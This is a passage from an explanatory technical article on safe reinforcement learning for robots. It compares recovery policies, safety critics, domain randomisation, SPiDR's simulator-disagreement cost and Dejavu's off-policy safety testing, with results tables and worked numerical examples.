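There were still fifteen unsafe events in three hours, or five an hour. The critic recognised 82 per cent of unsafe attempts in familiar conditions, but only 57 per cent when the team added distracting objects or rearranged the cables. *SEVI* offers no guarantee against violations, and notes that early in training the robot can switch repeatedly between the two policies near the edge of danger.

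### How a recovery policy can make things worse

A recovery policy complicates learning because some of the recorded movements come from a different policy. PPO, for example, assumes that the policy it is improving chose every action. Daneshmand and colleagues corrected this in SafeExplorer by leaving the recovery steps out of one part of the calculation. The direction in which to change the policy's settings w is

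∇J(w) = E[ ( Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ) · R ]

The sum covers only the steps on which the main policy was in control, while R is the return for the whole attempt, including the recoveries. The main policy therefore isn't reinforced or penalised for the recovery actions, but it still learns from their consequences. SafeExplorer also trains the main policy to imitate the recovery policy, but only on recoveries that succeeded.

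The recovery policy takes over when the robot's height or tilt strays too far from its normal posture. The permitted range starts tiny and widens during training. Experiments compared SafeExplorer with ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah, on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant and on the simulated Go1, with ten training runs for each.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
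| Falls with SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |
| Falls while training the recovery policy | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
| Reduction without those falls | 255-fold | 43-fold | 21-fold |
| Reduction with those falls included | 21-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.8-fold |

Which reduction matters depends on where the recovery policy learns. If it learns in a simulator and works on the real robot, the extra falls don't damage the robot. If it has to learn on hardware, most of the benefit disappears for the two four-legged robots unless many later tasks share the same policy.

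Results depend heavily on the quality of the recovery policy. On Ant, almost 9 per cent of recoveries ended in a fall. Two simpler methods with the same recovery policy averaged about 52,000 and 55,000 falls, compared with 37,600 for PPO. SafeExplorer did better, largely because it did not imitate failed recoveries. On another simulated robot, Walker2D, poor recovery policies caused about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a recovery policy before use, starting from positions in which the robot is about to fall.

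The timing of the takeover also matters. On Ant, the robot fell about 30,000 times when the permitted range was wide from the start and about 1,060 times when it widened gradually. Recovery also took up 28 per cent of all training steps on Ant, and a single recovery lasted eight seconds on average.

The Go1 still relied on the recovery policy at the end of training. The recovery policy controlled the robot about 5 per cent of the time, and reward was about 11 per cent lower without it. The experiments also do not show that a real robot could be trained this way from scratch, since eight million steps on Ant correspond to about 111 hours of movement. SafeExplorer could also refine a policy already trained in simulation, but the researchers did not test this on hardware.

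### Comparing and combining the safeguards

A penalty used only in simulated pretraining, as in SLAC's decoder, requires the least from the real robot. It needs no examples of real failures, no extra network during operation and no demonstrations of recovery. However, it cannot intervene once the real robot is moving.

| Safeguard | What it needs | Effect on learning the task | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
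| Penalty in simulation only | A simulator that contains the hazard | No interruptions, but fixed behaviours may exclude useful movements | The hazard was missing, or the reward outweighed the penalty |
| Limit on average cost | A separate cost and many attempts | The robot gives up reward to meet the limit | Accidents before the limit takes hold, and some afterwards |
| Safety critic | Examples of failure, simulated or real | A strict threshold can block the task | It misses unfamiliar dangers |
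| Latent safety filter | Labelled images, including failures | Not tested on a robot that was still learning | The world model lacks a movement or an outcome |
| Recovery policy | A reliable way out of near-failures and a good trigger | Faster with SEVI, but recovery can take up much of the practice time | A poor policy or a late takeover causes more accidents |

These safeguards could complement each other, because most of their weaknesses matter at only one stage of training. A limit with a Lagrange multiplier would suit the simulated training of SLAC's decoder. The robot would exceed the limit at first, but this does no harm in a simulator. The multiplier would increase the penalty for collisions if the skill reward began to outweigh it. The limit would have to be very low, since a decoder that is fairly safe on average can still contain one dangerous behaviour.

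A safety critic trained in the same simulator could predict whether a latent action will lead to a self-collision from the robot's current position. Before each decision, a program could use the critic to check all 1,024 latent actions and remove those whose predicted risk is above the threshold. This would catch actions that are safe from most positions but dangerous from a few, provided the critic received the positions of both arms.

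A second critic, using the depth camera, could check for obstacles between decisions. Lee and colleagues' arm checks for danger 50 times a second, so this critic could probably run with every SLAC motor command, ten times a second. If the predicted risk or the uncertainty became too high, the program would interrupt the latent action and start a recovery policy that slows the robot down and moves its arms apart. That policy could also learn in simulation, from thousands of starting positions just short of a collision.

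The task policy would then have to learn from interrupted actions. Recovery RL, an earlier method that Daneshmand and colleagues discuss, stores the task policy's proposed action together with what happened after the recovery policy took over. This works for algorithms that learn from stored experience, such as SLAC's. The robot would learn which latent actions tend to end in an interruption, and could choose others without first having an accident.

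Adding safeguards causes more false alarms, so designers would have to set the thresholds by measuring violations and task success together. They would have to do this first in a simulator that differs from the training simulator, and then on the robot at low speed.

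## When the simulator is wrong about what is dangerous

In simulation, a robot can learn only about the dangers that the simulator reproduces. Simulators misrepresent danger in several ways, and increasing the penalty for unsafe states helps with few of them.

### Kinds of simulator error

A simulator can omit a hazard altogether. If the simulated scene has no rubbish bin, the penalty for hitting one is always zero, whatever its weight. Raising SLAC's collision penalty from 0.2 to 200 would not have taught its decoder to avoid the bin that later stood in front of the real whiteboard.

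The simulator's geometry can be wrong. If a cable or cover sticks out 2 cm further than in the model, every real gap beside it is 2 cm narrower than the simulated one. A larger penalty for contact does little to compensate for this error. Hao found that when pillars were thicker than in training, a penalty for getting close helped far more than a 50-fold increase in the collision penalty.

Sensor readings can be wrong too. If a shoulder sensor is off by 2 degrees, a hand 60 cm away is about 2 cm from where the robot's software places it. Simulated sensors are exact unless designers add errors to them, and without those errors even a large penalty won't prepare the robot for this. Late readings have a similar effect. *Protective Policy Transfer* (Yu, Liu and Turk, 2020) describes an earlier project in which researchers measured a four-legged robot's motor response and sensor delay, added both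 to the simulator, and then successfully transferred a policy to the real robot.

A robot can also learn to exploit flaws in the simulator. The simulated Open Ant, for example, slid forward by jittering its feet. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (Yu, Huey and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dangerous case, in which a robot hand that had to push a football learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball, using contact behaviour specific to the simulator. A force penalty might have discouraged the blow if the simulated force was roughly right. But a larger penalty also increases the incentive to exploit errors in collision detection, for example by using poses that a learned detector wrongly classifies as collision-free.

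Finally, the dynamics can be wrong, so that a real arm moves differently from a simulated one given the same commands.

### A 3 cm gap and a 4 cm error

Suppose a simulated forearm swings towards the torso at half a metre per second and stops 3 cm short. The real motors respond 80 milliseconds late, so the real forearm would need another 4 cm to stop, and it hits the torso.

The simulated movement never causes a collision, so its collision penalty is zero at any weight. Other changes would help:

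- **A wider gap.** In Hao's main experiment, the distance penalty kept the gripper almost 5 cm from the pillars. That would leave nearly 1 cm here.
- **A slower arm.** At half the speed, the same delay adds only 2 cm, so the forearm stops 1 cm short of the torso. A larger weight on SLAC's penalty for big commands might therefore prevent a self-collision that a larger collision penalty could not.
- **A simulator that sometimes overshoots.** The collision penalty then has something to act on.

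To see how the last change works, suppose the simulated overshoot varies evenly between 0 and 5 cm. With a 3 cm gap, the forearm now hits the torso in 40 per cent of attempts. Widening the gap by a centimetre prevents a collision in a fifth of all attempts, so it reduces the average penalty per attempt by P/5, where P is the total penalty for one collision. If that centimetre also reduces other rewards by 0.05, the robot gains by widening the gap only when P is above 0.25. It would therefore keep no gap if P were 0.2 and the full 5 cm if P were 0.3.

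The size of the penalty matters only if the simulator sometimes produces the collision. If the designers had varied the overshoot only between 0 and 2 cm, even a very large penalty would have given the robot no reason to keep a gap of more than 2 cm, and the real forearm would still hit the torso.

### Varying the simulator during training

*Domain randomisation* trains a policy in many versions of the simulator, with different values for settings such as friction, mass and motor strength. With a separate limit on cost, the problem becomes

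maximise E_ξ[ J_ξ(π) ] subject to E_ξ[ C_ξ(π) ] ≤ d

where ξ is one set of simulator settings, J_ξ and C_ξ are the policy's expected reward and cost under those settings, and E_ξ is the average over all of them. A policy can meet this limit and still be unsafe under some settings, including those closest to the real robot.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a robot trained to stay within a safety limit in simulation can exceed it in reality, even when every simulator is close to reality. Suppose the robot can choose a bold or a careful action, and both may lead to a state that brings reward but also counts as unsafe. In every simulator, the bold action leads there 55 per cent of the time and the careful one 50 per cent. In reality, the figures are 60 and 55 per cent. If the limit is 55 per cent, training chooses the bold action, which earns more reward and just meets the limit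 in simulation. On the real robot, the bold action exceeds the limit, although the careful one would have met it.

Wider variation does not always solve the problem. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a simple model of its motion, then tested it in a simulator that included tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour. They widened the range of a throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the car still exceeded its cost limit in the test. Varying the throttle setting cannot reproduce tyre forces that the training simulator leaves out.

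### A cost where simulators disagree

SPiDR adds a cost wherever the randomised simulators disagree about what will happen next. At each training step, it applies the same action in several simulators, starting from the same state, and compares the results. The new cost is

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a)

v(s, a) = Σⱼ Var(s′₁ⱼ, …, s′ₙⱼ)

Here c is the ordinary cost, n is the number of simulators being compared, and s′ᵢⱼ is the j-th number in the next state that simulator i predicts. Var is the variance, which measures how spread out the predictions are, and λ sets the weight of the disagreement.

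Suppose four simulators predict that a forearm will be 1, 2, 4 and 5 cm from the torso after the next step. The average is 3 cm and the variance is 2.5 cm². If all four had predicted 3 cm, the average would be the same but the variance would be zero. Neither case involves a collision, so the ordinary cost is the same for both. SPiDR assigns a higher cost to the uncertain movement, so the robot learns to move in ways whose outcome is easier to predict.

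The reason for adding this cost is a limit on how much worse reality can be than simulation:

C_real(π) ≤ E_ξ[ C_ξ(π) ] + (γL / (1 − γ)) · E[D]

D is the distance between the simulated and real outcomes of one step, and L is the most that a small change of state can alter the later cost. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so small errors at each step can add up to a large difference in cost. If the training cost includes a penalty at least as large as the last term, a policy that meets the limit in simulation also meets it in reality. Nobody can calculate D without real data, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead.

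As and colleagues tested the method on two real robots with policies trained only in simulation. One was the four-legged Unitree Go1, whose legs can hit each other even when its joints are within their limits. To prevent this, the researchers counted a cost of 1 whenever any joint went beyond 75 per cent of its limit in either direction. They chose joint angles because the real robot measures them reliably, which reduces the risk from sensor errors.

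In ten trials on the Go1, SPiDR kept the cost within the limit. Ordinary domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on the robot. The two methods received similar rewards, so staying within the limit did not noticeably harm the robot's walking. With a third method, RAMU, the robot followed the commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, though RAMU was trained without domain randomisation. The experiment did not count contacts between the legs, so it shows that the robot avoided extreme joint angles but not how many self-collisions this prevented.

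The other robot was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A collision counted more towards the limit when the car had more kinetic energy, so a crash counted more than a light touch. Over five trials, SPiDR again stayed within the limit, while ordinary domain randomisation did not. SPiDR also earned more reward, because it drove more slowly and avoided overshooting the target.

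The researchers also tried a simpler remedy, a stricter cost limit in simulation, but the real car exceeded its actual limit even when the simulated limit was zero. This was partly because training never found a policy that met the zero limit in simulation. A stricter limit also requires the same extra caution everywhere, while SPiDR requires it mainly where the simulators' predictions differ.

If every simulator lacks the same obstacle, the robot can drive through it in all of them, so v is zero and the method misses the danger. The guarantee therefore assumes that the real robot behaves much like the randomised ones. The comparison also uses the same action in every simulator, so it does not directly account for a faulty sensor that makes the robot choose the wrong action.

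To set the weight λ, As and colleagues recommend starting with a value that makes the disagreement cost about as large as the ordinary cost, then lowering it in tests on the real robot until the measured cost approaches the limit. The first real trial can be safe if the initial weight is large enough, but finding a good balance takes further trials.

SLAC's simulated training could use the same penalty for differences between simulators' predictions, with motor delay among the settings that vary. But at the whiteboard, simulators with different contact settings would predict different results for many useful touches. Designers might therefore apply the penalty only to predictions of the positions of the robot's own limbs.

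### Staying within what the real robot has learned

Yu and colleagues use the example of a robot arm that has to reach a light bulb. A real barrier blocks the direct route, but the simulator does not include it. The best policy in simulation goes straight to the bulb, and more training there would not reveal that the real arm can't do this. A slower policy trained on real demonstrations goes round the barrier.

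Their method, SCORE, lets simulation improve the slower policy without adding movements that it could never have produced. It first trains a *base policy* on demonstrations from the real robot. This policy turns an observation o and a list of random numbers z into an action:

a = π_base(o, z)

SCORE then freezes the base policy and uses the simulator to train a second network that chooses z. In the strict version, the robot can take only actions that the base policy could produce from the same observation, a set called the policy's *support*. The second network can choose a fast movement every time, even if the base policy rarely produces it, but it cannot add a new route through the barrier.

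A more common restriction keeps the new policy close to the base policy's usual behaviour. Yu and colleagues tested it at several strengths on a task where the base policy succeeded in 30 per cent of real-world attempts. With a weak restriction, the robot learned a dangerous strategy, and with a very strong one it kept the base policy's mistakes. The best intermediate setting raised the success rate to 60 per cent, while SCORE raised it to 100 per cent.

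On eight tasks with a real arm and a four-fingered hand, including pouring a ball and picking up a credit card, SCORE raised average success from 37.8 to 89.9 per cent. The best alternative method reached 59.5 per cent. With SCORE, the robot also needed 36.8 per cent fewer steps than with the base policy. The main version of SCORE, which also makes small corrections to the base policy's actions and so can go slightly beyond the support, outperformed the strict version.

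These results measure success and speed, not collisions. The base policy may also be able to produce unsafe actions. Adding demonstrations with deliberate misses and recoveries raised SCORE's success on one task from 40 to 100 per cent, because the robot learned to recover from failed grasps. But if the demonstrations contain a dangerous movement, the base policy may be able to produce that too. Useful movements can also be missing from the data. A policy trained only to grasp cups could not learn to pinch a carrot, because it had never learned to pinch.

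SLAC also restricts its task policy to the behaviours of a frozen network, but these behaviours come from simulation, so they may include a route that is blocked by a real barrier missing from the simulator. SCORE takes its possible actions from the real world and uses simulation to choose among them. This protects better against hazards that the simulator lacks, but it requires demonstrations.

### Choosing simulated policies with the help of real trials

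Another approach is to prepare many policies in simulation and use real trials to find out which are safe. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) first divides the possible outcomes of a task into cells. For a robot that hits an ice hockey puck, each cell is a small area where the puck might stop. The program tries each policy under several simulated conditions, such as different amounts of friction, and records its lowest safety score. If two policies reach the same cell, it keeps the safer one.

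On the real robot, two statistical models predict the reward and safety of every stored policy. They start from the simulated results and change after each real trial. The next policy must satisfy

μ − κσ ≥ λ

where μ is its predicted safety score, σ the uncertainty of that prediction and λ the lowest acceptable score. The number κ sets how cautious the choice is. Among the policies that pass, the program picks the one with the greatest expected improvement in reward.

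Suppose the puck has to stay at least 10 cm from the edge of the table, κ is 2 and the uncertainty is 2 cm, so the check subtracts 4 cm from each predicted distance. A shot with a predicted distance of 16 cm passes, because 16 − 4 = 12 cm, while one at 13 cm fails, because 13 − 4 = 9 cm. With κ = 2, a shot that passes has at most a 2.3 per cent chance of breaking the limit if the model's predictions and uncertainty are accurate.

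Kaushik and colleagues tested this on a real Kuka arm in eight repetitions of 15 shots. They compared the full method with two reduced versions and with a method that searched for a policy directly instead of choosing from a prepared collection.

| Method | Highest reward before a violation (maximum 1) | Violations per 15 shots |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.97 | 0 |
| Safety model not updated with real trials | 0.89 | 4.4 |
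| Only one simulated friction value | 0.79 | 3.0 |
| Direct search | 0.43 | 0.72 |

The second row shows that varying friction in simulation was not enough to prevent violations in the real world. Almost a third of the real shots broke the limit, even though the policies were the safest the program had found across the simulated range of friction. Updating the safety model removed these violations. Each violation meant only that the puck came too close to the edge, which is much less serious than an arm hitting its own torso.

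The method could help with self-collision because its safety score is a distance. If a robot first tries a movement with a simulated gap of 8 cm and the real gap is 4 cm, the model lowers its predictions for similar movements. It could then reject the movement with a 3 cm gap before the robot tried it, whereas SLAC's yes/no collision signal would have recorded nothing unusual in the first trial.

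This would be harder to apply to SLAC's latent actions. In the hockey task, the robot starts again after each shot, but a latent action starts wherever the previous one ended, so a single safety score per action would not be enough.

*Protective Policy Transfer* also starts cautiously. The robot first uses only a policy that keeps it from falling. A task policy then takes control in the states that a safety estimate rates as most secure, and gradually in less secure ones. The search for settings has two phases, each ending at its first unsafe trial, so it involves at most two unsafe trials. The method works only if the protective policy copes with the new conditions better than the task policy does. All the experiments used simulated robots.

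A policy can also become less cautious as it learns which conditions it is in. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, train a network to summarise recent experience and infer the hidden properties of the environment. Without this information, a policy can't tell strong motors from weak ones, so if they require different actions, it must do badly with at least one of them, however long it trains.

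### Testing a new policy on old data

SafeAPT has to run a policy on the robot to learn how safe the policy is. Dejavu, which Tangri and Calliess describe in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (November 2026), tests a policy before it controls the robot. The method assumes that the robot already has a safe policy, which keeps running while a possible replacement is trained in simulation. The test uses only recordings of the safe policy.

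The first step is to reweight the recordings. Suppose the safe policy moves a sponge past the torso by a close route in 10 per cent of attempts and by a wide route in the rest, while the new policy would take each route half the time. Each recording of the close route gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each recording of the wide route gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If 1,000 recordings contain 100 close passes and 10 of those ended in a collision, the estimated collision rate of the new policy is 10 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.05. This is correct because the new policy would take a route with a 10 per cent risk in half its attempts.

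When an attempt contains several decisions, the weights multiply:

wₜ = Πᵢ₌₀ᵗ π_new(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The estimated cost of the new policy is the average of Σ γᵗ wₜ cₜ over the recordings. The calculation uses only real states, real costs and the known probabilities of the two policies, so an error in the simulator cannot bias the estimate.

The second step is to find an upper bound on the cost that remains valid however often the program checks it. Checking an ordinary confidence bound after every few recordings gives an unsafe policy many chances to pass by luck. Dejavu avoids this with an imaginary bet that the cost is below the limit. It starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each recording:

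Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ · (1 + bₙ(m − Yₙ))

Yₙ is the cost of the recording, scaled between 0 and 1, m is the limit on the same scale, and bₙ is the size of the bet. If the true average cost is at or above the limit, the stake does not grow on average. The probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, even if the program checks after every recording. The new policy passes when the stake reaches 1/α.

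Suppose there is no reweighting, the limit is a collision in 5 per cent of attempts, and α is 0.05, so the stake has to reach 20 for a policy to pass. With the largest bet that Dejavu allows, an attempt without a collision multiplies the stake by 1.026 and a collision halves it. At a true collision rate of 5 per cent, the average factor is 0.95 × 1.0263 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. A policy that never collides would pass after 116 attempts. Each collision would take about 27 more collision-free attempts to make up for.

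The third step is to divide a fixed failure budget among all future updates. If every test had a 5 per cent chance of approving an unsafe policy, an unsafe one would probably get through eventually. Dejavu therefore releases the budget α in shares of

1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, …

which add up to 1 even if the tests never end. In the experiments the budget was 7.5 per cent, so the first three shares were 3.75, 1.25 and 0.625 per cent. Each share covers all the tests against one safe policy. When a new policy passes, its test's portion of the budget moves on to later tests, which keeps them from becoming impossibly strict. When a policy fails, the next one can use the same recordings.

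Adding another 2.5 per cent for the chance that the first policy was unsafe gives a probability of at most 10 per cent of ever adopting a policy whose average cost exceeds the limit. An approved policy can still have accidents, as with other limits on average cost.

### What Dejavu assumes and what it costs

The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the simulator, but the amount of real data needed does. Suppose the cost limit is 5. A policy with a real cost of 4 is half as far below the limit as one with a real cost of 3. When random variation dominates, halving this distance can quadruple the number of recordings needed. If a poor simulator produces a policy with a real cost of 6, that policy should not be approved, however much robot time is spent collecting data. The only exception is the small risk of wrong approval that the budget allows.

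The guarantee does depend on several other assumptions:

- **The first policy is safe.** The designers know this already or verify it on the robot.
- **The policies share actions.** The old policy must sometimes take every action that the new one might take, or the recordings contain no evidence about it.
- **The weights have a known maximum.** Without one, a single unusual recording could dominate the estimate.
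- **The new policy has not learned from the test data.** It must not use real data or test results from the policy that is currently running.
- **Conditions stay the same.** Attempts are independent, with the same range of starting positions and unchanging dynamics. A worn joint or rearranged room would break this assumption.

The assumption about weights did not fully hold in the experiments. Dejavu caps each combined weight at about 2.7, so it underestimates the cost when a weight would have been higher, which is the dangerous direction for an error. Tangri and Calliess found that an average of 80, 92 and 98 per cent of the total weight remained after capping in the three tasks, when it should have been 100 per cent. Training the new policy to stay close to the old one reduces the problem.

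All three tasks ran in simulation, with a second simulator standing in for the real world. In one, a two-legged runner had to stay below a speed limit. In another, a small robot had to reach targets while avoiding hazards, and in the second simulator its motors were stronger and responded one step late. In the third, the agent had to cross a grid of ice. Each method ran 20 times per task.

Dejavu stayed within its failure budget in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. SPiDR was also safe, but needed a separately tuned penalty for each task. An older method of testing policies on recorded data was safe but hardly improved its policy. CPO, which learned directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but often used policies that exceeded the failure budget.

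Dejavu needed a lot of data to be safe. It used an average of 9.57 million "real" steps for the runner, 8.65 million for the small robot and 0.8 million for the ice. At ten actions a second, that would be about 11 days of continuous movement for the runner, 10 days for the small robot and 22 hours for the ice. SLAC's real-world training took 50 minutes per task.

### A task policy that keeps changing

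SLAC's task policy changes after almost every latent action, so one session contains hundreds of versions that each make a single decision, and Dejavu cannot test them all. If each version used one of the shares, the 600th test would have a permitted error of about one in five million. The task policy also learns from the robot's latest experience, but the test does not allow learning from data collected by the current safe policy.

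Designers could instead test a frozen version of the policy between sessions. The robot would collect data with an approved policy, and the new version would learn only from simulation and from data recorded before the last approval. This would give up much of SLAC's speed, because the robot could no longer use what it had learned five seconds earlier.

The robot would also need a safe policy to start with. Choosing latent actions at random is a natural candidate, because it tries all 1,024. SLAC had about one violation per 480 latent actions during training. If an attempt lasts a minute and contains 12 latent actions, this rate is roughly one violation in 40 attempts. Verifying that the rate is below one in 20, with α at 0.05, would take about 375 attempts, or more than six hours of movement. Random choices might cause more violations than a policy that is learning to avoid them.

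After that, the task policy could change only gradually. A random policy picks each value of a factor 25 per cent of the time. A new policy that always picked the same value would have a weight of 4 after one decision, which is above Dejavu's cap. To stay below the cap over 12 decisions, an update could raise the probability of a choice only from 25 to about 27 per cent in the worst case.

SLAC's structure would help when two task policies share the same decoder, because the decoder's probabilities cancel out and the weights multiply over 12 decisions instead of 600 motor commands. This advantage disappears when designers retrain the decoder. The new decoder might send motor commands that the old one almost never sent, and recordings of the old one would then be of little use for judging whether the new one is safe.
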